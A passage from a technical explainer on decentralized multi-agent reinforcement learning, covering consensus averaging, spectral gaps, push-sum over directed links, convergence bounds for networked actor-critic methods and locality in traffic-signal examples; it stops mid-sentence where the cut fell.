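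Now put N signals on a ring road, each giving weight 1/3 to its own copy and 1/3 to each neighbour's. The patterns are waves around the ring, and one step multiplies a wave with k crests by (1 + 2cos(2πk/N))/3. The slowest wave has a single crest, with half the ring above the average and half below. Its gap is

1 − λ = (4/3) sin²(π/N)

which matches the general formula for rings in *Distributed Detection* (2014).

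| Agents on the ring | Spectral gap | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.127 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.000013 | 350,000 |

A complete graph, where every agent communicates with every other, needs one round of averaging for any number of agents. On the ring, ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as many rounds, because averaging spreads information like a random walk, which travels only about √t links in t steps.

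These figures are for the worst starting pattern. If only one signal on the ring of 100 has detected a jam, most of the disagreement is in short waves that die out quickly, and the total disagreement falls a hundredfold in about 2,000 rounds.

### Which graphs agree quickly

The table gives the gap for 100 agents. Agents on the exponential graph weight their own copy and all incoming copies equally, and agents on all other graphs use Metropolis weights.

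| Graph | Neighbours per agent | Gap shrinks as | Gap at N = 100 | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 1/N² | 0.00033 | 14,000 |
| Ring | 2 | 1/N² | 0.0013 | 3,500 |
| Star | 1 (hub: 99) | 1/N | 0.01 | 460 |
| Square grid | up to 4 | 1/N | about 0.02 | about 230 |
| Expander | 4 | stays constant | about 0.11 | about 40 |
| Exponential | 7 | 1/log N | 0.25 | 16 |
| Complete | 99 | stays at 1 | 1 | 1 |

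The grid beats the ring because its sides are only √N agents long. An *expander* is a sparse graph without bottlenecks, meaning that any group of up to half the agents has many links to the rest. A sparse graph therefore doesn't always have a small gap. It can also need more messages than a dense one, as the ring does with 700,000 for its hundredfold cut, compared with 9,900 for the complete graph.

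The star, by contrast, is slow because its weights are symmetric. The hub averages all 100 copies and has the exact average after one round. But each outer agent must give the hub's copy the same weight that the hub gives the agent's copy, 1/100, so the outer agents move slowly towards the average. Choosing the best symmetric weights only doubles the spectral gap. If the hub sent out its average and the other agents adopted it, two rounds would be enough.

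Nedić and colleagues list convergence times of order N² for the star and N log N for the grid. Ying, Yuan and colleagues (2021) repeat the corresponding spectral gaps in *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training*. These times are loose upper bounds. For the star, the gap under the Metropolis rule used here is exactly 1/N.

In an exponential graph, each agent receives from the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places further along. Ying and colleagues proved that the spectral gap is 2/(1 + ⌈log₂N⌉) when the number of agents, N, is even. They also studied a version that needs less communication, in which each agent receives from one of these neighbours per round, in turn. If N is a power of two, the agents' copies agree exactly after log₂N rounds. For example, suppose four agents start with the values 12, 0, 0 and 0. Averaging with the next agent gives 6, 0, 0 and 6,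 and then averaging with the agent two places along gives 3 for everyone. With three agents, no real-valued weights produce exact agreement in two rounds.

Ying and colleagues had data centres in mind, where engineers can link any two machines. Roadside radios reach only nearby traffic signals, so the communication graph is usually something like a path or a grid.

### Averaging with a memory

Plain averaging ignores the direction in which a copy has been moving. *Accelerated averaging* uses it to extrapolate:

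x(t+1) = (1 + η)Wx(t) − ηx(t−1)

The coefficients sum to one, so the team average still doesn't change. On the ring of 100, the best constant η is about 0.902, and in the long run each round multiplies the disagreement by about 0.95 instead of 0.9987.

After t rounds of plain averaging, a pattern with eigenvalue λₖ is multiplied by λₖᵗ. With memory, the factor can be any polynomial p(λₖ) of degree t with p(1) = 1. Among these, Chebyshev polynomials stay closest to zero over the whole range from −λ to λ, and agents can produce them by changing η slightly from round to round. The number of rounds then grows as 1/√gap instead of 1/gap. Shrinking the patterns a hundredfold on the ring of 100 agents takes about 100 rounds instead of 3,500.

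The agents need to know the gap to choose η. Nedić and colleagues describe a version that needs only a rough upper limit on N and takes time that grows linearly with N on any connected graph with two-way links. The constant is large, though. With N known exactly, the theorem guarantees a hundredfold cut within about 8,900 rounds for 100 agents, which is more than plain averaging needs on the ring. For 1,000 agents, the guarantee is about 89,000 rounds, compared with 350,000 for plain averaging.

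### The floor set by distance

Information can travel at most one link per round, whatever the weighting scheme. Sharing information between all agents therefore takes at least as many rounds as the graph's *diameter*, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents farthest apart. The ring of 100 has a diameter of 50, so accelerated averaging is already within a factor of about two of this minimum.

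Scaman, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks*, turned this into lower bounds for learning. In their setting, each agent can compute exact gradients of its own bowl-shaped function, and the team wants the minimum of the average function. A gradient takes one unit of time and a message takes τ. To reach precision ε, any method needs time of order

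√κ (1 + τ × diameter) ln(1/ε)

in the worst case. The condition number κ is the ratio of the function's steepest curvature to its shallowest. The proof splits a hard function between two agents at opposite ends of the graph, so that each gradient reveals one new coordinate and the next one is always at the other end. Every step of progress then has to wait for a message to cross the whole graph.

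For methods that communicate only by multiplying with a fixed weight matrix, 1/√gap replaces the diameter in the bound, and Scaman and colleagues give an accelerated method that matches it. They measure the gap relative to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix like I − W, and take κ from the agents' individual functions. On a path, the diameter is N − 1 and 1/√gap is about 2N/π, so the two bounds are similar. On a star, the diameter is only 2, while 1/√gap is √N. The 1/√gap bound holds for a worst-case matrix built from a path, so it doesn't show that learning is slow on every graph with a small gap.

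*Optimal and Practical Algorithms for Smooth and Strongly Convex Decentralized Optimization* (2020) treats a block of accelerated rounds as a single step. On the ring of 100, a block of 31 rounds works as well as one round on a graph whose gap, as Scaman and colleagues measure it, is at least 1/4. These lower bounds don't carry over to actors, because a policy's return is not bowl-shaped. The diameter limit still applies, since an agent can't learn from a reward until information about it arrives.

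### What the graph costs an actor-critic

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gave one of the first finite-time rates for a networked actor-critic method. All agents see the same state, but each sees only its own actions and rewards. The target is a joint policy at which the expected squared length of the gradient is at most ε. The agents make about 1/ε policy updates, and for each one they:

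1. take about ln(1/ε) temporal-difference steps with their linear critics, each using a batch of about 1/ε samples and one consensus step;
2. run about ln(1/ε) further consensus steps on the critics without new data;
3. collect another batch of about 1/ε samples and average the rewards for each sample with their neighbours over about ln(1/ε) rounds;
4. update their own policies, using the averaged rewards and their critics.

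A batch of 1/ε samples reduces the gradient's variance to about ε, so the agents need as many updates as noise-free gradient ascent would. The number of communication rounds per update doesn't depend on batch size, because the agents share information about whole batches rather than single samples. In total, the agents need about ε⁻² ln(1/ε) samples, which matches the best known rate for a central learner, and about ε⁻¹ ln(1/ε) communication rounds.

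With ε = 0.01 and all constants set to one, the team makes 100 updates, each using 600 samples and 15 communication rounds, for a total of 60,000 samples and 1,500 rounds. Exchanging messages after every sample would take 60,000 rounds. Batching reduces the number of rounds more than the amount of data sent, because a reward message carries one number for every sample in the batch.

The spectral gap is hidden in those constants. The error bound contains the term σ^(2T′), where σ is the second-largest singular value of W (equal to λ when W is symmetric) and T′ is the number of averaging rounds per update. The theorem also requires

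T′ ≥ ln N / (2 ln(1/σ))

The ring of 10 agents needs 9 rounds per update, and the ring of 100 needs about 1,750, or about 175,000 rounds over 100 updates for rewards alone. An exponential graph with 100 agents needs only 9 per update. Accelerated averaging, which Chen and colleagues don't use, would achieve the same reduction on the ring of 100 in about 58 rounds per update.

With a sparse graph, this method needs more communication rounds but the same stated number of samples, provided that the agents can pause between batches to finish averaging. Traffic doesn't pause, so traffic signals would have to either discard the data they collect during averaging or learn from it with outdated critics.

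The published experiment provides little evidence about sparse graphs because it used a ring of six agents, which has a spectral gap of 1/3 with equal weights. Chen and colleagues' method clearly outperformed Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm, in which agents learn a model of the team's average reward. That model's mean relative error was more than 100%.

Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on the return itself. A variant using the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, comes within ε plus some approximation errors of the best return after about ε⁻³ ln(1/ε) samples. One of these errors measures how badly a VDN-style sum of separate functions, one per agent, fits the joint advantage, and more data doesn't reduce it.

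*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* contains a game that no such sum fits. Two agents earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. When both choose uniformly at random, the best-fitting sum is off by 0.75 for every joint action. If each agent chooses a less than a third of the time, the ordinary gradient leads both to b, an effect called action shadowing.

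### Updating after every sample

In Chen and colleagues' method, agents train their critics close to convergence before each policy update. Most software instead alternates single critic and actor steps. Luo and Li (2022) analysed this simpler scheme in *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, with both step sizes proportional to 1/√K, where K is the total number of steps. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires the actor's step size to become negligible relative to the critic's.

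The average squared gradient falls as log²K/√K, down to a floor set by the linear critic and by a mismatch between the states the agents visit and those used to define the discounted gradient. The team again needs about ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on the critic's target changing smoothly with the policy, so that a critic taking one step at a time stays close to it.

Luo and Li let agents go up to about K^(1/4) steps between consensus steps, which reduces the number of communication rounds to about ε^(−3/2). This version requires every agent to see the others' actions. In a variant that keeps actions private, the agents average noisy rewards for about ln(1/ε) rounds at every step. Ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, reaching ε = 0.01 takes 10,000 steps, with 1,000 rounds in the first version and about 46,000 in the second.

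Here the graph can also affect the number of samples, since learning continues while the agents still disagree. In Luo and Li's lemma on disagreement, the distance between the critics is proportional to the step size divided by the gap. This division multiplies the step size by about 8 on the ring of 10 and by 760 on the ring of 100. Even if the agents communicate at every step, the squared disagreement in the bound falls below the main error term only once K exceeds about 1/gap⁴, which is 3,800 steps on the ring of 10 and 3 × 10¹¹ on the ring of 100. The real delay may be much shorter, but the stated rate of ε⁻² guarantees little for large rings.

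In the more recent *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025), the agents are devices on a shared radio network. They average only their rewards, which are single numbers, and do not share their critics. The method again needs about ε⁻² samples. The paper gives its communication as about ε⁻² numbers, compared with d ln(1/ε) for an earlier method that shares critics with d parameters. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 numbers against 2,300. At higher precision, sharing rewards can take more communication than sharing critics. With the same d and ε = 0.01, it takes 10,000 numbers against 4,600.

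*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* drops consensus, so a small spectral gap doesn't slow its method. Each agent's critic uses only the states and actions of agents within k links. For a fixed policy, the critic's error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, but more data can't reduce it below a floor that depends on how much the distant agents matter and how well the critic's features fit.

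### N copies of a task, or N agents in one environment

None of these actor-critic theorems proves that a hundred agents learn a hundred times faster than one. The theorems that do prove such a *linear speed-up* apply to a different problem, in which all agents look for one common set of parameters and each collects its own independent data. For example, a hundred copies of a traffic simulator might train one policy for a single junction. Cheruiyot and colleagues treat learning across separate systems of this kind as federated reinforcement learning, where a server usually does the averaging.

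If each copy's gradient has variance v, the average of N independent gradients has variance v/N. A hundred signals on one road are another matter. They all experience the same traffic, so a sudden storm appears in every signal's temporal-difference error, and averaging a hundred copies of the same surprise doesn't reduce it. In general,

variance of the average = common part + private part / N

If the shared and private parts of the variance are equal, averaging over a team of any size can at best halve the total. In Chen and colleagues' method, each agent adds its own noise to its rewards for privacy. Averaging over N agents cuts the variance of this noise by a factor of N but does not remove the randomness in the shared state.

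The actors gain even less, because each signal has its own policy and another signal's score gives no information about how to change that policy. As in the sum-of-choices game, a larger team can make the gradient for each policy noisier. Agents that share one policy and hardly affect one another are closer to the case of independent copies.

Ying and colleagues' theorem applies to independent data, as does the one in *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (Kluger, Attia and Koren, 2026).

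| Result | Setting | What the agents average | What the theorem says about N or the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Common parameters, independent data | Model parameters and momentum | N-fold speed-up after an initial period that depends on the gap |
| Kluger and colleagues | Common parameters, independent data | Current solutions | Speed-up holds up to a maximum N that depends on the gap |
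| Scaman and colleagues | Common parameters, exact gradients | Gradient information | No noise to reduce; time depends on diameter or gap |
| Chen and colleagues | One shared environment | Critics and rewards | No N-fold speed-up; a small gap adds rounds |
| Luo and Li | One shared environment | Critics, and reward models or rewards | No N-fold speed-up; a small gap increases disagreement |
| *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* | One shared environment | Nothing | Error floor from ignoring distant agents |

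### Linear speed-up and its limits

Even with independent copies, the speed-up doesn't start at once. Ying and colleagues bound the average squared gradient after T steps by a quantity of order

σ²/√(NT) + Nσ²/(T × gap) + Nb²/(T × gap²)

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's gradient, and b² measures how much the agents' expected gradients differ. The first term is what a central server would achieve. It gives the N-fold speed-up, meaning that the team reaches a given precision in N times fewer steps but uses the same total number of samples. The graph adds the other two terms. They shrink faster than the first as T grows, so the graph's effect eventually becomes negligible, which *Asymptotic Network Independence in Distributed Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) calls asymptotic network independence.

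The initial period can be very long. If σ and b are both one, setting the first term equal to each of the others gives a length of about N³/gap² steps when all agents have the same kind of data, and N³/gap⁴ when they don't.

| Graph | Same kind of data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 62,000 | 3.8 million |
| Ring of 100 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Exponential graph of 100 | 16 million | 260 million |

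On a ring these periods grow as N⁷ and N¹¹. *Communication-Efficient Topologies for Decentralized Learning with $O(1)$ Consensus Rate* (2022) also gives N¹¹ for different data. A ring of 100 agents would be impractical if it really took 10¹¹ steps to benefit from the other agents, but these are upper bounds. Ying and colleagues' formula is clearly loose, because it gives a million steps for a complete graph of 100 agents, where averaging is exact and there should be no delay.

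Duchi, Agarwal and Wainwright (2010) proved in *Dual Averaging for Distributed Optimization* that the number of iterations their method needs grows as 1/gap, where the gap is the spectral gap of the communication graph. Lower bounds and simulations on several graphs confirmed this scaling. On a ring or path, the method needs about N²/ε² iterations, up to logarithmic factors.

Kluger and colleagues ask how many agents can divide a fixed budget of S samples before accuracy suffers. With more agents, each takes fewer steps, S/N, and messages have less time to spread. Their method combines accelerated learning with accelerated averaging. While the agents collect samples at one point, they use the same rounds to agree on the next. Up to constants and logarithms, its error is

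1/√S + N²/(gap × S²)

The first term is the sampling error that a central learner would also have. The second term is smaller than the first as long as N is at most about √gap × S^(3/4), whereas the best earlier limit on N was gap × √S.

If S is 100 million, the limit on a complete graph rises from 10,000 agents to a million. On a ring, the gap shrinks as agents join, so the limit is much lower, but it still rises from about 50 agents to about 1,900. Kluger and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound on paths, so no method in the same broad class can do much better on them.

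## What happens when links run one way or come and go?

One-way links can change the goal a team pursues instead of just delaying agreement. They arise easily because one radio may be stronger than another, messages may get lost, or an agent may listen without sharing its own data.

### Two signals and one link

Suppose signal 1 can transmit to signal 2 but not the reverse. Signal 1 keeps its own copy of each critic parameter and signal 2 averages both copies, so the rows of W are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Signal 2 chooses between plan X, which clears the road for signal 1's cars but keeps cars waiting on signal 2's side street, and plan Y, which divides the green time evenly.

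| Plan | Signal 1's reward | Signal 2's reward | Team average | Value in both critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | −10 | −6 | −2 |
| Y | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let each critic hold one number per plan. Each round, a signal moves its number towards its own reward by a fraction β of the difference, and then takes the consensus step. Signal 1 hears only itself, so its number converges to its own reward r₁. Signal 2's number settles at

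[w r₁ + (1 − w)β r₂] / [w + (1 − w)β]

where w is the weight it gives to signal 1's copy. With w = 1/2 and β = 0.1, that is −2.73 for plan X, and it approaches −2 as β shrinks. The team would do better under plan Y, but signal 2 learns plan X at the expense of its own queue. Both agents now maximise signal 1's reward.

### Which reward the critics measure

A general W has a *left eigenvector* for the eigenvalue 1, whose entries πᵢ are weights that sum to one and satisfy πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢWᵢⱼ. Zhang and colleagues' argument for the plain average still works with these weights in place of 1/N. A consensus step leaves the weighted average of the copies, Σᵢ πᵢωᵢ, unchanged. With linear critics, the local updates move this average as they would move a single critic whose reward is Σᵢ πᵢrᵢ.

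Once the copies agree, every agent therefore has the critic for the weighted reward Σᵢ πᵢrᵢ, and its actor learns to increase the corresponding return. The weights all equal 1/N only if the columns of W also sum to one. An agent whose messages no other agent receives has a weight of zero. More generally, all the weight belongs to the *source group*, the agents whose information can reach one another and everyone else but who receive none from outside the group. For the two signals, π = (1, 0).

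*Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Lin, Gupta and Liu, 2021) proves convergence to such a weighted combination for strongly connected graphs. Its main application is temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy. If the graph has one source group but isn't strongly connected, the source group learns on its own and the other agents' copies follow.

A strongly connected graph doesn't guarantee that every signal's reward counts equally. The one-way ring from A to B to C and back to A gave the plain average with half-and-half weights. If a link from A to C is added and each signal weights all the copies it holds equally, the rewards of A, B and C count for 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9. The extra link raises the spectral gap from 0.5 to 0.71, so the signals agree faster, but the goal they agree on favours A.

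If agents use different step sizes βᵢ, agent i's reward counts in proportion to πᵢβᵢ. Multiplying the step sizes of A, B and C by 3/4, 3/2 and 1 would therefore restore equal weights. But π depends on the whole graph, which an individual signal doesn't usually have information about, and no step size can make an agent's reward count if its πᵢ is zero.

None of this matters if all agents receive the same reward, since any weights that sum to one then give that reward back.

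Lost messages can also make one agent's reward count more than another's. Suppose two agents normally give each other's copy a weight of 1/2 and keep their own copy when a message fails. If every message from agent 1 arrives but half of agent 2's are lost, the rows of the average weight matrix are (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and agent 1's reward counts twice as much as agent 2's. The rewards count equally if messages fail equally often in both directions. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers this case because it requires the columns of the weight matrix to sum to one only on average.

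### Senders and receivers

A graph can also have several source groups. Ying and Sayed (2014), in *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, analysed this case for distributed estimation, where each agent fits parameters to its own stream of data and averages them with its neighbours'. They divide the network into *sending* sub-networks, each strongly connected and closed to outside messages, and *receiving* sub-networks, which hear from senders but never reach them. (They use "weakly connected" only for graphs with such a division, whereas the usual definition also includes strongly connected graphs.)

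Each sending group converges to its own solution. For the receivers, split W into W_RS, the weights they give to senders, and W_RR, the weights they give to one another and themselves. Their parameters stop changing when x_R = W_RS x_S + W_RR x_R, which gives

x_R = (I − W_RR)⁻¹ W_RS x_S

The receivers' own data don't appear in this formula. In one simulation, two agents had to separate different pairs of classes, and the receiver gave the sender's copy a weight of only 3%. The formula gives 0.03/(1 − 0.97) = 1, so the sender has full control. The receiver ended up with the sender's dividing line, which was wrong for the receiver's data, even though the receiver had enough data to find the right one.

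This result requires small step sizes. In the two-signal example, with w = 0.03 and β = 0.1, signal 2's own reward would still make up 76% of its estimate. With β = 0.001, it would make up only 3%. If β keeps shrinking, the sender eventually determines the receiver's estimate, but this takes longer when the receiver gives the sender less weight.

A second simulation had two sending groups, whose data pointed to the values 1 and 1.5, and three receivers, whose data pointed to 1.25. Although the receivers exchanged messages, they settled at different values, about 1.22, 1.18 and 1.11, because each gave a different total weight to the two senders.

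Similar behaviour has been found in social learning, where agents choose among a few hypotheses instead of estimating a number. In Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016), *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, each agent updates its beliefs from private signals using Bayes' rule and then averages them with its neighbours'. Under certain conditions, the senders determine the receivers' beliefs whatever the receivers observe, and different receivers can end up with different beliefs. In Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2019), *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs*, agents average the logarithms of beliefs instead. Each receiver then becomes certain of one hypothesis, but neighbouring receivers may settle on different ones.

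The formula for repeated averaging also applies to critics, because the consensus step is the same. The estimation proofs don't carry over directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a temporal-difference update isn't the gradient of any well-defined objective, and they use shrinking step sizes, while the estimation results use constant ones. For linear critics and a fixed policy, the weighted-average argument works instead. Each sending group runs its own networked temporal-difference learning, and the influence of the receivers' rewards goes to zero as β does.

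The analogy weakens once policies change. In estimation, a receiver can't affect a sender's data, but a traffic signal that sends no messages still affects other junctions through the cars it releases. If all agents are estimating the same quantity, ignoring some agents' data at worst reduces precision, and can even help. In another of Ying and Sayed's simulations, about 10% of the receivers' data were outliers. One-way links protected the senders from these, while a fully connected network learned a distorted boundary. In a team of traffic signals, however, each agent's rewards are part of the team's goal, so ignoring them leaves the cars at its junction out of that goal.

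Suppose A and C both send to B but receive nothing. If B weights the three copies of the critic equally, its own copy converges to the midpoint between A's and C's. The signals then no longer maximise a common objective. A and C each maximise their own reward, and B maximises the average of those two rewards, which leaves out its own queue.

### Push-sum

On a strongly connected graph, agents can recover the plain average without two-way links, but not with the usual local methods. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that the Metropolis rule and pairwise gossip, in which two agents at a time average their copies, both need links in both directions. They also rule out broadcast gossip, in which one random agent at a time transmits to its neighbours, because a single run can end away from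 the average. Zhang and colleagues, however, count it among the schemes their theorem allows. Its errors are random and new rewards keep arriving, so the errors can cancel over time even though they wouldn't in a single round of averaging.

*Push-sum* lets the weights be uneven and measures the distortion. Each agent holds a value x and a counter y, which starts at 1. In each round it:

1. divides both numbers into equal shares, one for itself and one for each agent it sends to;
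2. adds up the shares it holds and receives;
3. uses the ratio x/y as its estimate.

Each sender chooses the shares it sends, so the columns of the weight matrix sum to one and the totals of x and y stay the same. The rows need not sum to one, so x accumulates at agents that receive a lot. Because y accumulates in the same proportions, dividing x by y removes the distortion.

In the ring with the extra link from A to C, the agents start from 12, 0 and 0. A divides its numbers into thirds, while B and C divide theirs into halves.

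| Round | A: x / y | B: x / y | C: x / y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 / 1 = 12 | 0 / 1 = 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 4 / 0.83 = 4.80 | 4 / 0.83 = 4.80 | 4 / 1.33 = 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.33 / 0.94 = 3.53 | 3.33 / 0.69 = 4.80 | 5.33 / 1.36 = 3.92 |
| 3 | 3.78 / 1.00 = 3.80 | 2.78 / 0.66 = 4.20 | 5.44 / 1.34 = 4.06 |
| 4 | 3.98 / 1.00 = 3.97 | 2.65 / 0.66 = 4.00 | 5.37 / 1.33 = 4.03 |

All three ratios approach the true average of 4, whereas ordinary averaging on this graph would end at 5.33. The method adds one number to each message and requires each sender to know how many agents receive its messages. Counting receivers is easy with cables but harder with a radio that broadcasts to whoever is in range.

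Push-sum fails on a graph that is only weakly connected. If signal 1 sends to signal 2 but receives nothing back, it sends away half of x and half of y each round, so its ratio stays at its starting value. Signal 2 accumulates the rest and finds the average. The failure is worse for a critic that is learning, because signal 1's counter halves every round and dividing by it doubles the effective step size each time. A step size of 0.1 becomes about 100 after ten rounds, and the critic diverges. The convergence proof of Lin and colleagues (2019) relies on strong connectivity to keep every counter above a positive minimum.

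No rule would let signal 1 take signal 2's rewards into account, because signal 1 receives no message that depends on them.

### Links that come and go

Agents don't need to be connected at every moment. Suppose agent A sends to B in one round, B sends to C in the next, C sends to A in the third, and the cycle repeats. No single round connects all three agents, but the links from any three consecutive rounds together form a strongly connected graph. Lin and colleagues (2021) call a sequence of graphs *uniformly strongly connected* if there is some L for which the links from any L consecutive rounds together form a strongly connected graph.

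Such a window is enough because agents keep part of what they have heard. Until every copy contains something from A, each window includes a link from an agent that has it to one that does not, so it reaches at least one more agent per window. After N − 1 windows, every copy therefore contains something from every agent. If every non-zero weight is at least η, each contribution has a weight of at least η^((N−1)L), so the largest difference between copies shrinks by at least a fixed fraction.

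The guaranteed fraction can be tiny. For push-sum, Lin and colleagues (2021) bound the factor by which disagreement shrinks per round by

(1 − 1/N^(NL))^(1/L)

With three agents and L = 1, the bound is 0.963, so cutting the disagreement a hundredfold takes up to 122 rounds. With L = 2, it takes up to about 6,700 rounds, and with ten agents and L = 1, up to about 5 × 10¹⁰. These are worst cases. On the three-signal graph in the table above, each round multiplies the disagreement by about 0.29 in the long run, so about four rounds are enough. If the links of a fixed graph all work in the same one round out of every L, agreement takes L times as long, and L rounds of new rewards make the copies diverge between exchanges.

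One-way links that change over time can also keep the weights on the rewards from settling. In the three-round cycle with half-and-half weights, an update counts for 1/2 if its agent is about to send and for 1/4 otherwise. Each signal gets the larger weight once per cycle, so over time their rewards count equally. Lin and colleagues (2021) assume that the weights settle, and report that in simple simulations the critics fail to converge when they don't, even if the weights change periodically. With a constant step size, the critics would keep shifting with the current weights. With shrinking steps, a regular cycle should average out, unless the rewards follow the same rhythm, as they might at traffic signals. A graph that alternates between two patterns, keeping each for longer and longer, is harder because the critics have time to adjust to each pattern before the next switch.

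If the links run both ways whenever they work and the agents use Metropolis weights, the columns of the weight matrix sum to one in every round. The goal then stays the plain average however the links change, and the window affects only the speed of convergence.

If, however, A and B permanently lose contact with C but can still exchange messages with each other, their critics converge to the average of their own two rewards, and C's critic converges to C's reward. A and B can then learn to clear their queues by sending cars to C faster than C can handle them. Losing a single one-way link can be as damaging as a full split. If one link breaks in a directed ring of a hundred signals, the signal just after the break receives no messages. It is then the only signal whose information reaches all the others, and all hundred end up maximising its reward.

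### Push-sum in multi-agent learning

Lin and colleagues (2019) combined push-sum with the first actor-critic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. Each agent computes its temporal-difference error from the ratio z = ω/y, adds the resulting update to ω, and then sends its shares of ω and y. The actor uses z as its critic. With linear critics, the original convergence guarantee holds on any fixed, strongly connected graph.

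In a second version, each agent picks one critic parameter at random and sends only its share of that parameter and its share of a separate counter kept for it. With 1,000 parameters, this cuts the message from 1,001 numbers to two, but if the choice is uniform, an agent sends each parameter only about once every 1,000 rounds. The theorem still guarantees convergence, but it doesn't show that total communication falls. Lin and colleagues leave that comparison to later work and report no experiments.

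Push-SA (Lin and colleagues, 2021) handles changing graphs and has a finite-time error bound, but it only evaluates a fixed policy. Part of the bound falls roughly as log²t/t after t rounds, and another part tends to zero at an unspecified rate.

*Distributed TD Tracking with Linear Function Approximation over Directed Communication Networks* (Yang, Zhao and Liu, 2026) also has agents evaluate a fixed policy, but with two weight matrices. In its method, PP-DTD, each agent keeps a *tracker*, an estimate of the direction in which the whole team's data would move the critic. Agents send out shares of their trackers, as in push-sum, so mixing leaves the trackers' total unchanged. They mix the critic parameters by ordinary averaging, using a matrix whose rows sum to one. Uneven averaging weights do no harm here because every agent moves along the team's direction instead of its own. The squared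 error falls as 1/T after T steps, the same rate as for a single temporal-difference learner.

Push-SA requires each sender to know how many agents it sends to. A sender in PP-DTD also needs to know its receivers to divide its tracker correctly. Yang and colleagues say PP-DTD has an advantage over Push-SA because its agents need not know how many messages their neighbours receive, but Push-SA doesn't require that either.

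Neither of PP-DTD's two message graphs has to be strongly connected, but at least one agent must be able to receive tracker shares from every other agent and send parameters to every other agent, directly or through others. Together, the two graphs therefore still give every agent a route to every other. For example, trackers could flow inwards to a single hub and parameters outwards from it, much as with a central server.

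## When can an agent ignore distant agents?

Consensus methods carry information from every agent to every other, but much of it may be unnecessary. A traffic signal at one end of a city hardly affects a junction at the other end. If influence fades fast enough with distance, each signal can learn using only information from its surroundings.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, any agent may affect any other. In Qu, Wierman and Li's model, each agent i has its own state sᵢ, and its next state depends only on its current state, its action and the current states of its neighbours in the interaction graph. The agent chooses its action from sᵢ alone, and its reward rᵢ depends on sᵢ and that action. The team maximises the discounted sum of the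 average reward. Examples include a road network, where a road's state is the number of cars waiting to make each turn, and a wireless network, where two users interfere if they share an access point.

### Why influence fades

The *κ-hop neighbourhood* of agent i contains all agents within κ links of it on the interaction graph, including itself. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of agent i's own rewards, starting from joint state s and joint action a. The *exponential decay property* holds if, for every agent, radius κ and policy, changing the states and actions outside the κ-hop neighbourhood changes Qᵢ by at most

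c × ρ^(κ+1)

where c and ρ are constants and ρ is below one.

The property always holds with discounting. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) proves a version of this by comparing two runs of the system that use the same random draws. The runs start identical within κ links of agent i but differ farther away.

1. After one step, the states within κ − 1 links still match, because each depends only on states at most one link away.
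2. Each further step brings the differences at most one link closer, so agent i's rewards match up to and including step κ.
3. From step κ + 1 on, the rewards may differ by up to r̄, the largest possible reward. With discounting, these differences add up to at most γ^(κ+1) × r̄/(1 − γ).

So ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, then Qᵢ lies between 0 and c, and the bound is a fraction γ^(κ+1) of that range.

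| Discount factor γ | Bound at κ = 3, as a share of the range | κ needed for 10% | κ needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 21 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 229 | 458 |

At γ = 0.5, an agent can safely ignore everything more than a few links away, but at γ = 0.99 and κ = 3, the bound is too loose to be useful. Lowering γ would tighten the bound, but it would also change what the agents are trained to optimise. For example, with ten-second steps and γ = 0.5, a car waiting a minute from now counts for less than 2% as much as a car waiting now.

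The bound describes the worst case, in which influence crosses one link at every step and arrives at full strength. If cars need three steps to reach the next junction, the rate improves from γ to γ³. Qu and colleagues (2019) also prove a faster rate, γμ, when the distribution of each agent's own state and action converges to its long-run form, with the distance between them shrinking by a factor of μ per step.

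Influence can also travel faster than one link per step. Suppose each signal reacts to queues up to m links away, and its action affects the next junction. A difference in queues can then cross m + 1 links in a step, so the decay rate weakens to γ^(1/(m+1)). If signals react to their direct neighbours' queues (m = 1), they need about twice the radius for the same guarantee.

### Decay without discounting

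Many networked methods maximise the long-run average reward, which has no discount factor to shrink later effects. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that some NP-hard problems, such as graph colouring, fit this model, so an agent's influence can't always decay with distance. The paper proves that it does decay when agents interact weakly.

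Let Cᵢⱼ be the largest change in the distribution of agent i's next state that a change in agent j's current state can cause. They measure the change by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For j = i, the coefficient also covers changes in the agent's own action. The condition is

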